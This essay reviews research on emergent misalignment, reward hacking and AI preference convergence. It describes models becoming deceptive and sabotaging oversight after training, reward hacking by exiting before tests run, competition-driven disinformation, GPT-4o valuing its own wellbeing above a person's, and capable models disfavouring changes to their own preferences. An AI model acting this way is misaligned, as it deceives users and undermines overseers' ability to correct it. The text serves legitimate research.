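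The rates of misaligned answers support the same conclusion. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three misaligned models on 168 questions from outside their training areas, asking each question eight times. The models trained on medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases, respectively. These rates are worrying for anything people rely on, but most of the answers were not misaligned.

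In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and scored them separately for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in misconduct, so the bad answers seem to be responsible, rather than the test questions or fine-tuning in general. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct often had very different profiles. One might have become more deceptive, for example, and another more willing to explain something dangerous. It would therefore be a mistake to treat "misaligned" as a single goal that all these models have.

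### Larger models and longer training

The effect is also less common than the early papers suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training with a different random seed, only two of 12 openly available models showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models were generally more susceptible. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, was given a sentence to complete about what it would do after a betrayal. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote about a gun and a victim begging for their life.

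*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions another replication, in which misalignment stayed well below 1% and the trend with model size was never statistically significant. The replication tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, so its results may be compatible with a threshold at a larger size.

If larger models do generalise more broadly from narrow training, this bears on the extreme likelihood claim that a system's intelligence is no guide to its goals. Training on the same insecure code would change a large model's conduct but barely affect a small one's. The direction of the change, however, would depend on the training data. A very capable model might also generalise more broadly from examples of kindness, but it would make more of any bad examples that slipped in.

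Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, before any misalignment was detectable. Stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided the misalignment in five of the seven runs that would otherwise have produced it. So a model can learn a skill without acquiring the disposition that often comes with it. The same should be true of good conduct, so a model may become very skilled at cooperation without yet becoming any kinder.

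### The apparent reason for the conduct

What a model generalizes from training may depend on its apparent reason for the behavior it is trained on. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the misalignment mostly disappeared when the requests said that the user wanted the insecure code for educational purposes. The code was the same, but writing it now helped the user. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the other replication found somewhat more misalignment in its educational version than in the original model. The apparent motive seems to matter, but a helpful one may not be enough to make the training harmless.

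Suppose one model trains on thousands of examples in which players cooperate because they would suffer for defecting, and another trains on the same moves made out of concern for the other player. If models pick up the motives their training examples appear to show, the first may learn prudence and the second kindness. That could count against the hope that suffering for hostility will teach models to care about others. This is an inference from experiments on misconduct, so someone should test it directly by training two copies of a model on identical cooperative moves with different reasons attached.

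Experiments on reward hacking raise a related problem. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that hacking learned in the kind of training a company uses for its products could spread to other misconduct. Wang and colleagues got a narrower result from real coding tasks. Their model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

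The narrower result is what one might expect if the model had learned misconduct as a means to a high score. Deceiving people and undermining their checks are useful to a system whose goal is to score high by any method, while praising genocide is not. But the result would also fit a model that had only learned a family of related tricks, so it doesn't prove that a high score was the model's goal.

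*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether changing what hacking means to a model could prevent misalignment from spreading. It first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting early or writing in the expected answers. The documents didn't stop misalignment from spreading. Apparently, a model can read thousands of times that something is acceptable without this determining what it learns from doing it. The educational requests may have worked better because each example included the innocent reason.

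Ordinary commercial rewards can also teach bad conduct. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience. They trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. Misconduct rose in most of the comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under one training method, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

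The increases are mostly small in absolute terms, and they don't show that a model wanted to deceive anybody. The audience liked certain messages, and some of them happened to be false. Still, the experiment shows how competition can reward hostile conduct when the people it harms aren't the ones giving the reward. A reader who believes a false post usually can't retaliate.

### Preferences that become more alike with scale

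*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models differ less from one another in what they prefer than less capable models do. If intelligence and goals were independent, both groups should show about the same amount of difference. The study asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. It then used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each event.

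More capable models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Across several model families, the estimated values of different models also became more similar as their general ability rose.

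This convergence is evidence against complete independence between intelligence and goals, if the models' answers reflect their goals. It is weaker evidence that intelligence leads to particular goals, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap is why the models' preferences converge. Students who share a textbook will also give more similar answers as they learn it better, even where the textbook is wrong. A very capable model trained on the writings of another species might not agree with any of these models.

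Shared data is no defense of the extreme likelihood claim, though, because that claim is about agents made by the same process. If the process is training on human text, and more capable models reliably absorb more of the values in it, then a model's capability does help us predict its values. Shared data undermines only the inference from these models to intelligent agents in general.

Some of the convergence may arise because small models answer more erratically than large ones, which makes two small models look different even if their values are the same. Suppose two small models have identical values, but each one's measured preferences correlate only 0.5 with those values. Their measurements will then correlate about 0.25 with each other. If two larger models also have those values and the correlation for each is 0.95, their measurements will correlate about 0.90. Preferences would appear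 to converge with size even though all four models have the same values. Another possible explanation is that large models have had more training in how an assistant should answer.

Not all the values the models converged on are reassuring. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, more capable models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, with some exceptions, while their preference for non-coercive power showed no trend with scale. That pattern is roughly what the critics would predict. But the models had no power to gain or lose by answering, and a model trained on a lot of text will have learned that people disapprove of coercion.

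More capable models also rated future changes to their own preferences less favourably, especially large changes. This gives some support to the stability claim. However, Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that current models resist such changes, and giving a described change a low rating is very different from preventing it.

Critics have questioned whether models have a single preference ranking and whether that ranking is connected to their behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues' method treats inconsistent answers as random noise around one underlying order of preference. If that were right, a model that chose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds systematic violations of this rule, for example in GPT-OSS-20B's answers to dilemmas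 about whom a self-driving car should spare.

A model that switches between several rankings would produce such violations. If it uses the ranking A > B > C 40% of the time, B > C > A 30% of the time and C > A > B 30% of the time, it will choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, but A over C only 40% of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but the model has no single set of preferences. Which ranking it uses might depend on the question, much as some models' cooperation depends on the labels in a game.

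*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives more support to the original measurements. It repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, such as animals and countries, and a single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to estimate it. But it also found that outcomes ranked higher in a model's stated preferences fail to work as incentives for it. A model may therefore have consistent preferences without having much of a goal.

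Researchers could separate the effect of intelligence from that of shared text by training models of several sizes on collections of writing with very different values. If models trained on different collections had more similar goals the larger they were, that would be much better evidence that intelligence favours certain goals. If the larger models instead converged on the values in their own collections, capable models would be learning their values from their training text.
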